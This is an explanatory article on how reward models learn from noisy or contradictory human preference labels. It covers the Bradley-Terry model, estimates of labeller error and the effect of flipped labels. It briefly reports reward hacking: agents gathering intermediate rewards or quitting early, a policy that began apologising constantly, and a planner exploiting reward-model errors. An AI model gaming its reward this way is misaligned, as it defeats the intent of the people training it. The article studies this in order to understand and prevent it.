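# Robustness of learned reward models to noisy and self-contradictory human feedback

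## How does a machine learn a reward from human comparisons?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function turns each result into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that its later actions earn higher rewards. The rule the system uses to choose its actions is called its policy. The reward is easy to write down for a board game, but nobody has a good formula for a household robot or a car in city traffic, and a rough one can reward the wrong behavior. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes examples of this problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Some agents accumulated intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others quit a game early to avoid a penalty.

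Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces the hand-written reward formula with a learned one. People look at two behaviours and say which they prefer. A neural network, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to score how good a behaviour is, and the policy is then trained to score well. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made it work with deep neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots. Their contractors watched clips of one to two seconds and compared each pair in three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The researchers also taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which they had no reward function,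 with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of work. Developers of language models use the same method, except that people compare two written answers to a prompt.

### From a button press to a score

The racing-car study that later sections examine is a simple example. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) uses a driving game seen from above, in which the policy controls steering, gas and brake. A person sees two clips side by side, each 20 time steps long. Each clip is called a segment, and the request to compare them is called a query. The car has barely moved in the left clip but has taken a turn cleanly and stayed on the road in the right one, so the person presses "Right".

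The software stores that answer as a preference label μ, which is 1 if the person prefers the first segment, 0 if they prefer the second, and 0.5 if they prefer neither. Here μ is 0. Other values between 0 and 1 can record how much a preference should count. A person who cannot judge the segments skips the query, and the pair never enters the training data.

The person has scored nothing, only picked a side. The reward model, by contrast, outputs a number for every time step, and the sum of those numbers over a segment is the segment's return. Something has to connect two returns to one button press, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that works much like chess ratings. If R₁ and R₂ are the two returns, then

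P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the left clip a return of 0.40 and the right clip 1.50. The difference is 1.10, and exp(1.10) is about 3, so the model predicts three-to-one odds, or a probability of 0.75, that a person picks the right clip. Equal returns would give 0.50, and a difference of 2.20 would give 0.90. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every clip's return leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot fix a zero point, and a return of 5 is meaningful only relative to other returns.

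Training consists of making the predicted probabilities agree with the labels. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, which for one query is

loss = −[μ log P(first preferred) + (1 − μ) log P(second preferred)].

With μ = 0, only the second term is nonzero, and the loss is −log 0.75, or about 0.29. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss, which here means raising the right clip's return relative to the left's. Once the difference has grown to 2.20, the loss has fallen to about 0.11. If the person had called the clips equal, μ would be 0.5 and the loss at a difference of 1.10 would be 0.84. The lowest possible loss would then be 0.69, at a difference of zero, so training on a tie brings the two returns closer together. If the person presses the wrong button, training raises the return of the worse clip relative to the better one.

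A single comparison doesn't show why the person preferred one clip. The car may have gone further or handled a turn, or the person may have responded to some irrelevant feature of the picture, and the label applies only to the total over 20 steps. More queries narrow down the possible reasons, because one scoring rule has to fit them all. Kazantzidis and colleagues used 500 queries in the basic version of the game, about an hour of a person's time, but some ambiguity remained. When they changed the colours of both the road and the grass, the car drove much worse. They think the reward model had come to associate grey with areas to stay on and green with areas to avoid.

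### Two ways to use the reward model

The first is ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy acts, the reward model scores the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more probable. Christiano and colleagues ran this alongside the collection of new comparisons, so that people kept judging what the policy had most recently learned to do. For language models, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage of training, because the reward model is imperfect and a policy that moves far enough can exploit its weak points. In the version that Liu and colleagues set out, the policy maximises the average reward minus τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. A larger τ keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

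The alternative is planning, which doesn't require training a policy network. Kazantzidis and colleagues first built a world model, a simulator that a neural network learns from recordings of earlier drives. To choose actions, the controller generates a set of random action sequences, runs each one through the simulator, adds up the rewards that the reward model predicts, and keeps the sequence with the highest total. The car carries out the first few actions of that sequence, and then the controller plans again from the car's new state. This planning routine, called model predictive control, serves as the policy. Kazantzidis and colleagues note that they could have trained a policy inside the simulator instead, but that would have taken extra time.

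### Why a search for high scores finds the errors

Both methods search many possible behaviours for the ones that score best. Each score is the behaviour's true value plus some error, so a top-scoring behaviour may be good, overrated, or both, and a wider search is more likely to find one that is badly overrated. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes the same effect for errors in a learned simulator, where a planner systematically selects action sequences whose predicted returns are too high, particularly in regions without data.

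Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, show that the true gain from choosing among plans can fall short of the predicted gain by at most σ × s, where σ is the spread of the reward model's errors across the plans under consideration and s measures how strongly the planner concentrates on its top-scoring plans. For a planner that divides its weight equally among the best k of N plans, s is √(N/k − 1), which is 0 if it does not select at all and about 16 if it takes the single best of 256. An error that raises every plan's score equally is harmless because it does not change their order.

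They also measured the effect on a simulated robot arm opening a drawer. The planner searched around a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, which opened the drawer in all 10 runs when used without the planner. One author labelled 300 pairs of clips without seeing the true returns, and the resulting reward model ranked 97% of held-out comparisons correctly, the highest accuracy of any they trained. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with gentle search but in none with hard search. In a recorded episode, it pulled at the air in front of the handle. Hard search on the true reward did better than the imitating policy, so the learned reward caused the failure on this task. Results differed on other tasks, as harder search helped with opening a window but hurt a hopping robot's performance even with the true reward. All the tasks were simulated, and the two authors provided the human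 labels for the arm tasks.

In a reinforcement learning experiment, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on endlessly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives a language-model example in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy began to apologise persistently, and training collapsed.

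### Four things that go by the name of noise

Where the author expressed a preference in the drawer labels, it matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time. Most feedback is noisier, and "noise" can mean at least four different things.

The simplest cause of a wrong label is a slip. The person sees that the right-hand clip is better but presses "Left", or has misread the instructions. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) define annotation errors as labels that people assign for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness, misunderstood instructions or interface faults. Better training and clearer guidelines can often reduce these errors.

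Near-ties also produce errors. When two cars cover almost the same stretch of road, the person has no real preference and answers at random, so half of the answers will reverse whatever small difference exists. The Bradley-Terry model allows for these errors, since a difference of 0.10 in return gives the better car only a 0.52 probability of being preferred. The drawer experiment suggests some caution about treating them as harmless. The author had been unable to tell 55 of the 300 pairs apart. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they left out those 55, it never did, even with the rest in true order. Leaving out 55 pairs at random did no such harm, so the close pairs evidently held information that the planner needed.

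Contradictions are harder to classify. A person may answer the same query "Left" on Monday and "Right" on Thursday, or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function can satisfy such a cycle, because the three differences in return must add up to zero and so cannot all be positive. If the three answers count equally, the best fit gives A, B and C the same return. Simple reversals are common. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers three days apart and chose the same side 68% of the time. The reversals were not necessarily mistakes. According to *InterSocialBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people want companion robots to behave, repeating one question cannot distinguish inattention from a change of context or preference. Two opposite answers cannot both fit a fixed ranking, but people may not have the fixed ranking that the formula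 assumes.

Finally, two people may want different things. One likes a car to cut a corner close to the kerb, the other likes it to go wide, and each reports that accurately. When Kazantzidis and colleagues brought in a second labeller, many of the disagreements concerned debatable clips of this kind. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes such subjectivity from error. It suggests retraining or filtering the annotators to address error, and improving the instructions or revising the labelling scheme to address subjectivity. Xu and colleagues would go further and preserve the variation for its own sake. That is more a value judgement than a finding, though they cite evidence that pure error accounts for under a quarter of the disagreements in two collections of language-model comparisons.

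So only slips and random answers to near-ties are plainly errors, and the standard formula handles only the second kind well. Under Bradley-Terry, wrong answers die out as the difference in return grows, but people also misclick on obvious comparisons. Christiano and colleagues (2017) therefore built a constant error rate into their preference model, assuming a 10% chance that a person answers uniformly at random. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 × P + 0.05, so the 0.75 of the driving example drops to 0.725, and no comparison can go above 0.95. Since half of the random answers are right by chance, this amounts to a 5% error rate on obvious comparisons. They assumed this rate rather than measuring it in their contractors. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) later gave simulated teachers one setting for how closely their answers follow the difference in reward and another for the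 chance of an accidental flip.

Neither model has a term for a labeller who changes their mind, or for two labellers with different aims. One labeller might always prefer the tight corner while the other always prefers the wide one. If the training data pool their answers, the loss is lowest when both corners have the same return, so the reward model is the same as if both labellers had been indifferent.

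## How often do people contradict themselves and each other?

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer one comparison in ten at random. Researchers have measured such rates by checking people's answers against the same person's later answer, another person's answer, a known reward function or a statistical model's prediction, and their results range from under 2% to 60%. Much of that spread probably comes from what the answers were checked against rather than from how careful people were.

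### Asking the same question again

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. The chatbot had used stored facts about the person for only one of the answers. People chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. The 68% agreement mentioned earlier comes from 75 pairs that ten of these people judged again three days later, without seeing their first choices. They stuck to their choice in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called one answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better.

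The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval around the 68% runs from about 57% to 78%, and it would be wider if it accounted for each person having judged several pairs. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. A changed answer is not necessarily a reversal, since moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a change.

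Repeat agreement is not yet an error rate. Suppose that a person has a fixed preference and that each answer misreports it with probability e, independently of the other answer. The two answers agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − e)², or if both are wrong, which has probability e². The agreement rate a is therefore

a = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e + 2e²,

and solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2.

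For a = 0.68 the square root is 0.6, so e is 0.20. People changed about one answer in three, but a change needs only one error in two attempts, so the error rate per answer is lower. (The equation has another solution, 0.80. Repeated answers alone can't distinguish a person who is right 80% of the time from one who is wrong 80% of the time, so one has to assume that people are right more often than not.)

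The calculation also assumes the same error rate for every comparison, which is unlikely. At the other extreme, a person might be certain about some pairs and guess on the rest. Guesses agree half the time, so 68% agreement would mean guessing on 64% of the pairs and getting half of those wrong, for an average error rate of 0.32. If people do no worse than guessing on any pair, the average error rate must lie between 0.32 and the rate calculated above.

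| First preference | Same side after three days | Error rate, all pairs equally hard | Error rate, certainty or pure guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 73.9% | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Slight | 58.6% | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| All | 68.0% | 0.20 | 0.32 |

In the Bradley-Terry model, an error rate of 0.20 corresponds to a difference in return of about 1.39. The error rate also limits how often a reward model can match people's answers. If each answer has a 0.15 chance of being wrong, a model that predicted everyone's settled preferences perfectly would match 85% of their answers, because only the answers are noisy, not the predictions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its best model's 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people agreed with themselves, but that rate is not the ceiling.

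The estimate misses errors that a person makes both times, because it assumes that errors are independent. In the same study, the best predictors of a strong preference were that an answer had more headings and that it was longer. If one regards a preference for long, neatly formatted answers as a mistake, people will make that mistake on both days, and the repeat test will count it as agreement. Suppose people were reliably wrong on 10% of the pairs and made independent errors on the rest. The same 68% agreement would then mean that about 31% of judgments were wrong, rather than 20%. People who remember their first judgment and repeat it will also look more reliable than they are, while those who have sincerely changed their minds will look less reliable, because the test counts the change as an error.

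### Failing to notice a swapped answer

People might catch some of their own mistakes if they saw their answers again. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether they notice when the answer on the screen is not the one they chose. The method, called choice blindness, comes from a psychology experiment in which people chose between photographs of faces. When the photograph they had chosen was swapped for another, people did not notice 87% of the time.

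Wu recruited 50 people online to each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of about 160,000 training comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. On half of the trials, a new page then showed the chosen answer alone, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and participants had to give a reason. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed only the rejected answer, with no A or B label.

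Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps. They didn't object to the other 91%, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected at all. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

The 91% measures how often people failed to notice a swap, not how often they make errors on their own, because the software recorded their choices correctly before it changed the display. (Wu studied the effect of wrong labels separately, by training reward models on them.) The 91% may also overstate how often people missed a swap. In 69 of the 200 trials (34.5%), the written reason still fitted the answer that the person had originally chosen. In 42 it fitted the swapped answer, and in 71 it was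 too vague to tell. Nine people who raised no objection during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some participants may have noticed it and not thought it worth mentioning. Professional labelling tools often keep both answers on the screen, which should make a swap easier to spot.

Still, the result suggests that asking people to confirm their choices would miss many mistakes. Someone who presses the wrong button and then sees "their" answer is in much the same position as Wu's participants, most of whom did not object. Asking for a written reason worked somewhat better than asking for confirmation would have, since about a third of the reasons described the answer the person really preferred. But someone would have to compare each reason with both answers to find the mistakes.

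### Answers without a settled preference

The error-rate calculation assumes people have a fixed preference that they sometimes misreport. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many answers don't reflect such a preference, especially on questions of value. They draw on survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers.

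Answers can be divided into four types. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference and answers only because the task requires it. A person forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever stands out, so different wording or a different day may change it. A measurement artefact results from a faulty task or a careless reading. A genuine preference reflects something the person values, though it may not be fully settled.

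Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, for cases of people contradicting themselves. They found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points, and by 35 points on average. They then sorted the cases by hand.

| Type | Cases | Example, with one person's ratings | Proposed treatment |
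|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt: 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen the labellers |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection: 63, 85 | Use for training |

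The researchers selected only inconsistent cases, so the table can't show how common non-attitudes are among all answers. They also classified each case partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such content, so their finding that every inconsistent rating of a greeting was a non-attitude is nearly circular. A changed rating also doesn't always change a comparison, because an answer that drops from 87 to 54 still ranks above one rated 40.

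The paper does not settle how common inconsistency is. In its main analysis, 136 of 683 pairs of similar items in PRISM (20%) received ratings at least 15 points apart from the same person. An appendix that uses the same similarity threshold reports 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%).

The test of rewording used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. The share more than 30 points apart varied by subject. It was 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One person rated one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0.

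In four other pairs, the researchers considered one prompt worse than the other, for instance because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to an animal. Raters scored the milder prompt more than 15 points above the worse one in 7.9% of the paired ratings. This is the closest their data come to showing wrong answers on a safety comparison, but the figure is based on only four pairs, and one researcher decided which prompt should rank higher.

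Their most quoted result is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average. If these results hold, inconsistency makes safety judgements more lenient as well as noisier, and averaging over more people of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias.

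However, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency within themes, such as self-harm or privacy, rather than across repeated answers. They divided the variance of each person's ratings on a theme by the variance of random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who rates every self-harm prompt 95 counts as consistent, while someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones counts as less consistent. Some of the leniency may therefore come from raters distinguishing between cases.

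The appendix also describes a simulation with panels of five annotators. Drawing the panels only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. Since removing the more consistent half also changed many verdicts, a good part of the effect may come simply from changing who sits on the panel. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators by consistency would improve a reward model.

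### What makes an answer wrong?

People agree with each other even less than they agree with themselves in the repeat test. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the people who labelled HH-RLHF about 63% of the time, and Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Wu infers from the 63% that 10–15% of the labels are noise. The formula above gives about 25% if both groups make independent errors at the same rate. The same 63% would also result if the researchers were always right and the labellers were wrong 37% of the time, or if nobody was wrong and the two groups wanted different things from a chatbot, as the two labellers of the driving clips sometimes did from a car.

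A known reward function seems to be a firmer standard for checking human labels. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked labels for a task from the Adroit set, in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen. They found that the labels contradicted the task's reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other, and concluded that the labels were exceptionally noisy.

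Noise alone is a poor explanation for the 60%, though, because people who pressed buttons at random would contradict the reward only about half the time. Unless someone reversed labels while processing the data, the labellers must have been following some other criterion. They may, for example, have preferred a hand that held the pen securely to one that brought it closer to the target position. Such labels are errors by the standard of the reward, but they may accurately report what the labellers saw as better. Yang and colleagues still used these labels to train policies that earned respectable returns on the task. However, their method also imitated recorded behaviour on this task, which could account for much of the success, so the returns don't show that the labels were good.

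The highest estimates for language-model data come from software. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab on five public datasets. This tool looks for labels that conflict with a statistical model's predictions. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, a collection of preferences between Reddit comments, but only 3.6% of HelpSteer and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF. Labeller carelessness alone is unlikely to explain a more than 25-fold difference between datasets.

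The form of the labels is a likelier explanation. Pan and colleagues work with scores for single answers. HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF contain such scores, for helpfulness and severity of harm, but HH-RLHF records only which of two answers a person preferred. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in it, exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs, so the tool seems to have examined each answer separately. A rejected answer can be good if the other one was better, and a chosen answer can be poor if the other one was worse. In both cases, a model given only one answer will classify the label as wrong, even though the person compared the two correctly. The 39% may therefore reflect how poorly a single answer predicts the outcome of a comparison more than how many comparisons people got wrong.

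## What does a wrong answer do to the learned reward?

In the simplest case, wrong answers make a reward model understate people's preferences without changing their order. That case is uniform noise, in which every answer has the same chance e of coming out reversed. Let P be the probability that people would choose the first segment if nobody slipped. A label favours the first segment if someone prefers it and answers correctly, or prefers the other one and slips. The share of labels in its favour is therefore

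P′ = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P.

With a flip rate of 0.2, a preference probability of 0.9 for one segment becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74 in the labels. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of labels favoring that segment, so with enough labels the reward model learns 0.74. Its reward margin, the gap between its scores for the preferred and the rejected segment, falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

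Subtracting one half from both sides gives P′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(P − ½). When e is below one half, flips pull every probability towards one half but not past it. When e is exactly one half, the labels contain no information, and when e is higher, the reward model learns the reverse preference. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove the same formula in *ROPO* for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The random answers that Christiano and colleagues allowed for also follow this formula, with e = 0.05.

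### Why a policy can still suffer

Flips shrink strong preferences more than weak ones. This table gives the reward margin that best fits the labels.

| Flip rate | Margin for a 60% preference | Margin for a 90% preference | Margin for a 99% preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 1.52 | 2.11 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 40% | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

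When 20% of labels are flipped, no reward margin can exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, however certain people are. Without flips, a 99% preference has about twice the margin of a 90% preference, but with 20% flips it has only 1.3 times as much.

This matters because a policy has to weigh risks as well as rank outcomes. Suppose people prefer a fast lap to a slow one 90% of the time and a slow lap to a crash 99% of the time, and make no other comparisons. Relative to a slow lap, the learned reward is 2.20 higher for a fast lap and 4.60 lower for a crash, so driving fast has the higher expected return as long as it ends in a crash less than 32% of the time. If 20% of the answers are flipped, these differences shrink to 1.05 and 1.35, and the break-even crash rate rises to 44%. The reward model still ranks the three outcomes correctly, but a policy trained on it would accept more crashes.

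Flipped labels also leave the reward model's other faults in place. Wu randomly reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models of two sizes on the result. In the smaller model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. As the real signal shrank, length accounted for more of the score. A policy optimized for that score will then produce more long answers that aren't especially good.

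Pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons that a reward model ranks correctly, barely reflects the damage at low flip rates. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, although it changed the model's choice on 11% of the held-out pairs. Most of these changes must have cancelled out, with almost as many pairs going from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The average margin showed the effect more clearly. Wu estimates that it halved at a flip rate of 16% in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one.

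The formula predicts halving at 25% flips for weak preferences and earlier for strong ones. The smaller model fits that prediction, but the larger one withstood more flips than the formula allows, which Wu suggests may reflect its greater capacity. The models did lose confidence as the formula implies. The share of confident, correct predictions fell from 39% to almost nothing at 50% flips, while confident wrong predictions did not become more common.

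### How many more labels does noise require?

If flips only shrink the signal, more labels can make up for them. Among n labels for a close comparison, the share favouring the better segment typically differs from its expected value by about 1/(2√n). A flip rate of e multiplies the expected share's excess over one half by 1 − 2e. Keeping that excess as large relative to the random error takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

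For example, if people prefer one segment 60% of the time, it takes about 65 answers for the majority to be right with 95% probability. If 20% of answers are flipped, it takes about 185, and if 40% are flipped, about 1,690. Flips increase the number of answers needed by a larger factor when the comparison is obvious. If everyone agrees that a crash is worse, one correct label is enough, but with 20% flips it takes a majority vote over seven labels to be right at least 95% of the time. By the same rule, the 500 queries in the racing-car study would be equivalent to about 180 clean ones at a flip rate of 20%, and 20 at 40%.

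Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, find the same growth rate for language-model policies. They use a loss function that corrects for a known flip rate, and show that the error in the learned policy is at most of order

(1 / (1 − 2e)) × √(d / n),

where d is the number of adjustable parameters and n the number of labels. Keeping this bound fixed again requires n to grow as 1/(1 − 2e)². The proof covers policies that are linear in a fixed set of features, before the conversion to probabilities, so it doesn't directly apply to training a whole network. It is also an upper bound, which shows how many labels suffice rather than how many are necessary.

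Without any correction, Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, reach nearly the same rate. They model a language model's internal representations as two clusters, one for each correct answer, and analyse a limited number of training steps. With N labels, the share of new comparisons that the model gets wrong stays near zero as long as the flip rate is below

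½ − c√(log N / N),

where c is smaller the more tightly each cluster is packed. Solving for N gives 1/(1 − 2e)² again, apart from a logarithmic factor. This helps explain why accuracy can hold up until the flip rate is close to one half and then fall quickly. However, their measure counts a comparison as correct whenever the preferred answer scores higher, by however little. The guarantee therefore covers the ranking of two answers, but not the size of the margin, which the fast driver in the earlier example depended on.

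### Errors that do not average out

Both the counting argument and the flip formula assume that there are enough correct labels to outweigh each wrong one. In training, each label changes the difference in return between the two segments in proportion to the gap between the label and the model's prediction. If the model gives the better segment a probability of 0.9, a correct label pushes the difference up with a strength of 0.1, and a wrong label pushes it down with a strength of 0.9. Nine correct labels therefore balance one wrong one, and the prediction stays at 0.9.

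The balance depends on all ten labels acting on the same difference. Most real datasets have only one label per pair, and a large network can learn details that distinguish one pair from all the others. It may then fit the wrong label separately, with no other labels to oppose the push of 0.9. Liang and colleagues see this as a weakness of DPO, since the labels that most contradict the model's current prediction have the strongest influence. That influence helps correct the model's mistakes, but it does harm when the label is wrong.

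Pan and colleagues argue that standard training inevitably makes reward models memorise errors. Their argument starts from splitting the expected loss for an answer x into two parts,

(1 − ρ(x)) × loss on the correct label + ρ(x) × loss on wrong labels,

where ρ(x) is the chance that x has a wrong label. The formula is correct, but it doesn't establish memorisation by itself. For yes-or-no labels, the flip formula shows that the minimum of this sum is still on the correct side whenever ρ(x) is below one half. Memorisation is a problem of limited data, where a network can fit the particular labels it has instead of the average over all the labels people might have given. Where ρ(x) exceeds one half, the minimum itself is on the wrong side, and more labels from the same people make the model more confidently wrong.

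Developers report that reward models memorise their training data. According to *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, the reward models' performance collapsed on a second pass through the same data. Cohere therefore made only one pass in the first stage of training, which used about 4 million lower-quality comparisons. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) reports a milder problem, that the loss on held-out comparisons can rise after one pass. Neither finding shows how much of the damage comes from wrong labels, because a network can also overfit correct ones.

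*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) measures counterfactual memorisation, which is roughly how much a model's prediction for an example depends on having trained on that example. On two datasets of human preferences, the reward models memorised easy pairs with a large margin more than difficult ones. They also learned shortcuts specific to a dataset, such as which language model had written an answer. On new pairs, they relied too heavily on simple features such as length and compliance with the request. Memorised errors may therefore be a smaller part of the problem than Pan and colleagues suggest, though memorising a confident wrong label on an easy pair would still be harmful.

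### Answers that no longer add up

Flips also create a mismatch in the Bradley-Terry model that more labels can't remove. The model assumes that differences in return add up. If people prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.9 each, each gap in return is 2.20, so A is 4.39 above C and people should prefer A to C with probability 0.988. Flipping 20% of the labels lowers the first two probabilities to 0.74 and the third to 0.79. But a probability of 0.74 implies a gap of 1.05, and two such gaps add up to 2.09, which implies 0.89 for A over C instead of the observed 0.79.

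No set of returns fits all three numbers. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit has two gaps of 0.82, which predicts probabilities of 0.69 for each step and 0.84 for the outer pair. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the general problem as a bias in the log-odds, which the Bradley-Terry model equates with a difference in return. Their corrected loss removes this bias if the flip rate is known.

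In this example the compromise keeps the order, but it may not do so for segments that people never compare directly. Suppose people prefer A to C 99.9% of the time, B to D 90% of the time and D to C 90% of the time, and nobody compares A with B. Without flips, A's learned reward is 6.91 above C's and B's is 4.39 above C's, which implies that people would prefer A to B about 92% of the time. With 20% flips, the gap between A and C shrinks to 1.38. The gaps between B and D and between D and C shrink to 1.05 each, which puts B 2.09 above C. The reward model now ranks B above A and predicts that people would prefer B 67% of the time, even though it still ranks every pair that people compared correctly. A neural network also draws on similarities between segments, so it may avoid this reversal. But people compare only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, and the policy will depend on many comparisons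 that nobody made.

### Opposite answers and cycles

Two opposite answers to the same query have an exact equivalent. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, compare robot movements with the same labels as the racing-car study, including 0.5 for a tie. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the first segment. One label of 1 and one of 0 have a combined loss of

−log p − log(1 − p).

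Let p be the reward model's predicted probability that a person prefers the first segment. Two opposite votes on the same pair have a total loss of −log p − log(1 − p). A tie has a loss of −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p), so two ties have the same total, which is 1.67 at p = 0.75. Because the totals are equal at every value of p, two opposite votes and two ties have the same effect on training. Likewise, seven votes for the first segment and three for the second have the same effect as ten labels of 0.7.

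This is why the two labellers with opposite tastes in corners had the same effect as indifferent ones. Yuan and colleagues criticise single reward models for averaging a crowd's incompatible judgements in this way. Contradictory answers pull the returns of the two clips together, whereas a missing answer leaves them unchanged. If someone correctly prefers a safe clip to a crash, then presses the wrong button when the same query comes up again, the two answers train the reward model to rate the two clips as equally good.

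A cycle pulls returns together too, but in a less obvious way. Suppose people compare A with B, B with C, and C with A equally often. They choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. At the best fit, each segment's predicted wins must add up to its observed wins. A wins 0.9 of its comparisons with B and 0.4 of those with C, a total of 1.3. B's total is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0, which requires the gap between A and B to equal the gap between B and C. Calling this gap g and the logistic function σ, the condition for A is

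σ(g) + σ(2g) = 1.3,

and the solution is g ≈ 0.42. The reward model ranks A first, B second and C third. It predicts a 60% preference for A over B, where people chose A 90% of the time, and a 70% preference for A over C, where 60% of the answers favoured C. Two strong preferences have become weak ones, and the model has overruled a majority.

Disagreement between people with consistent rankings couldn't produce this particular cycle. Anyone with a fixed ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three percentages could add up to no more than 200%, but they add up to 240%. If the same people answered all three queries, at least 40% of them must have given cyclic answers.

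Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average probability of beating the others. In the cycle, the fit ranks A first, B second and C third because they win 65%, 50% and 35% of their comparisons on average. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a reward model that can give each option any score. Under those conditions, flipping answers at a uniform rate e preserves the whole ranking, because it turns every average win rate w into e + (1 − 2e)w. A and B could switch places in the earlier example only because people had left some pairs out.

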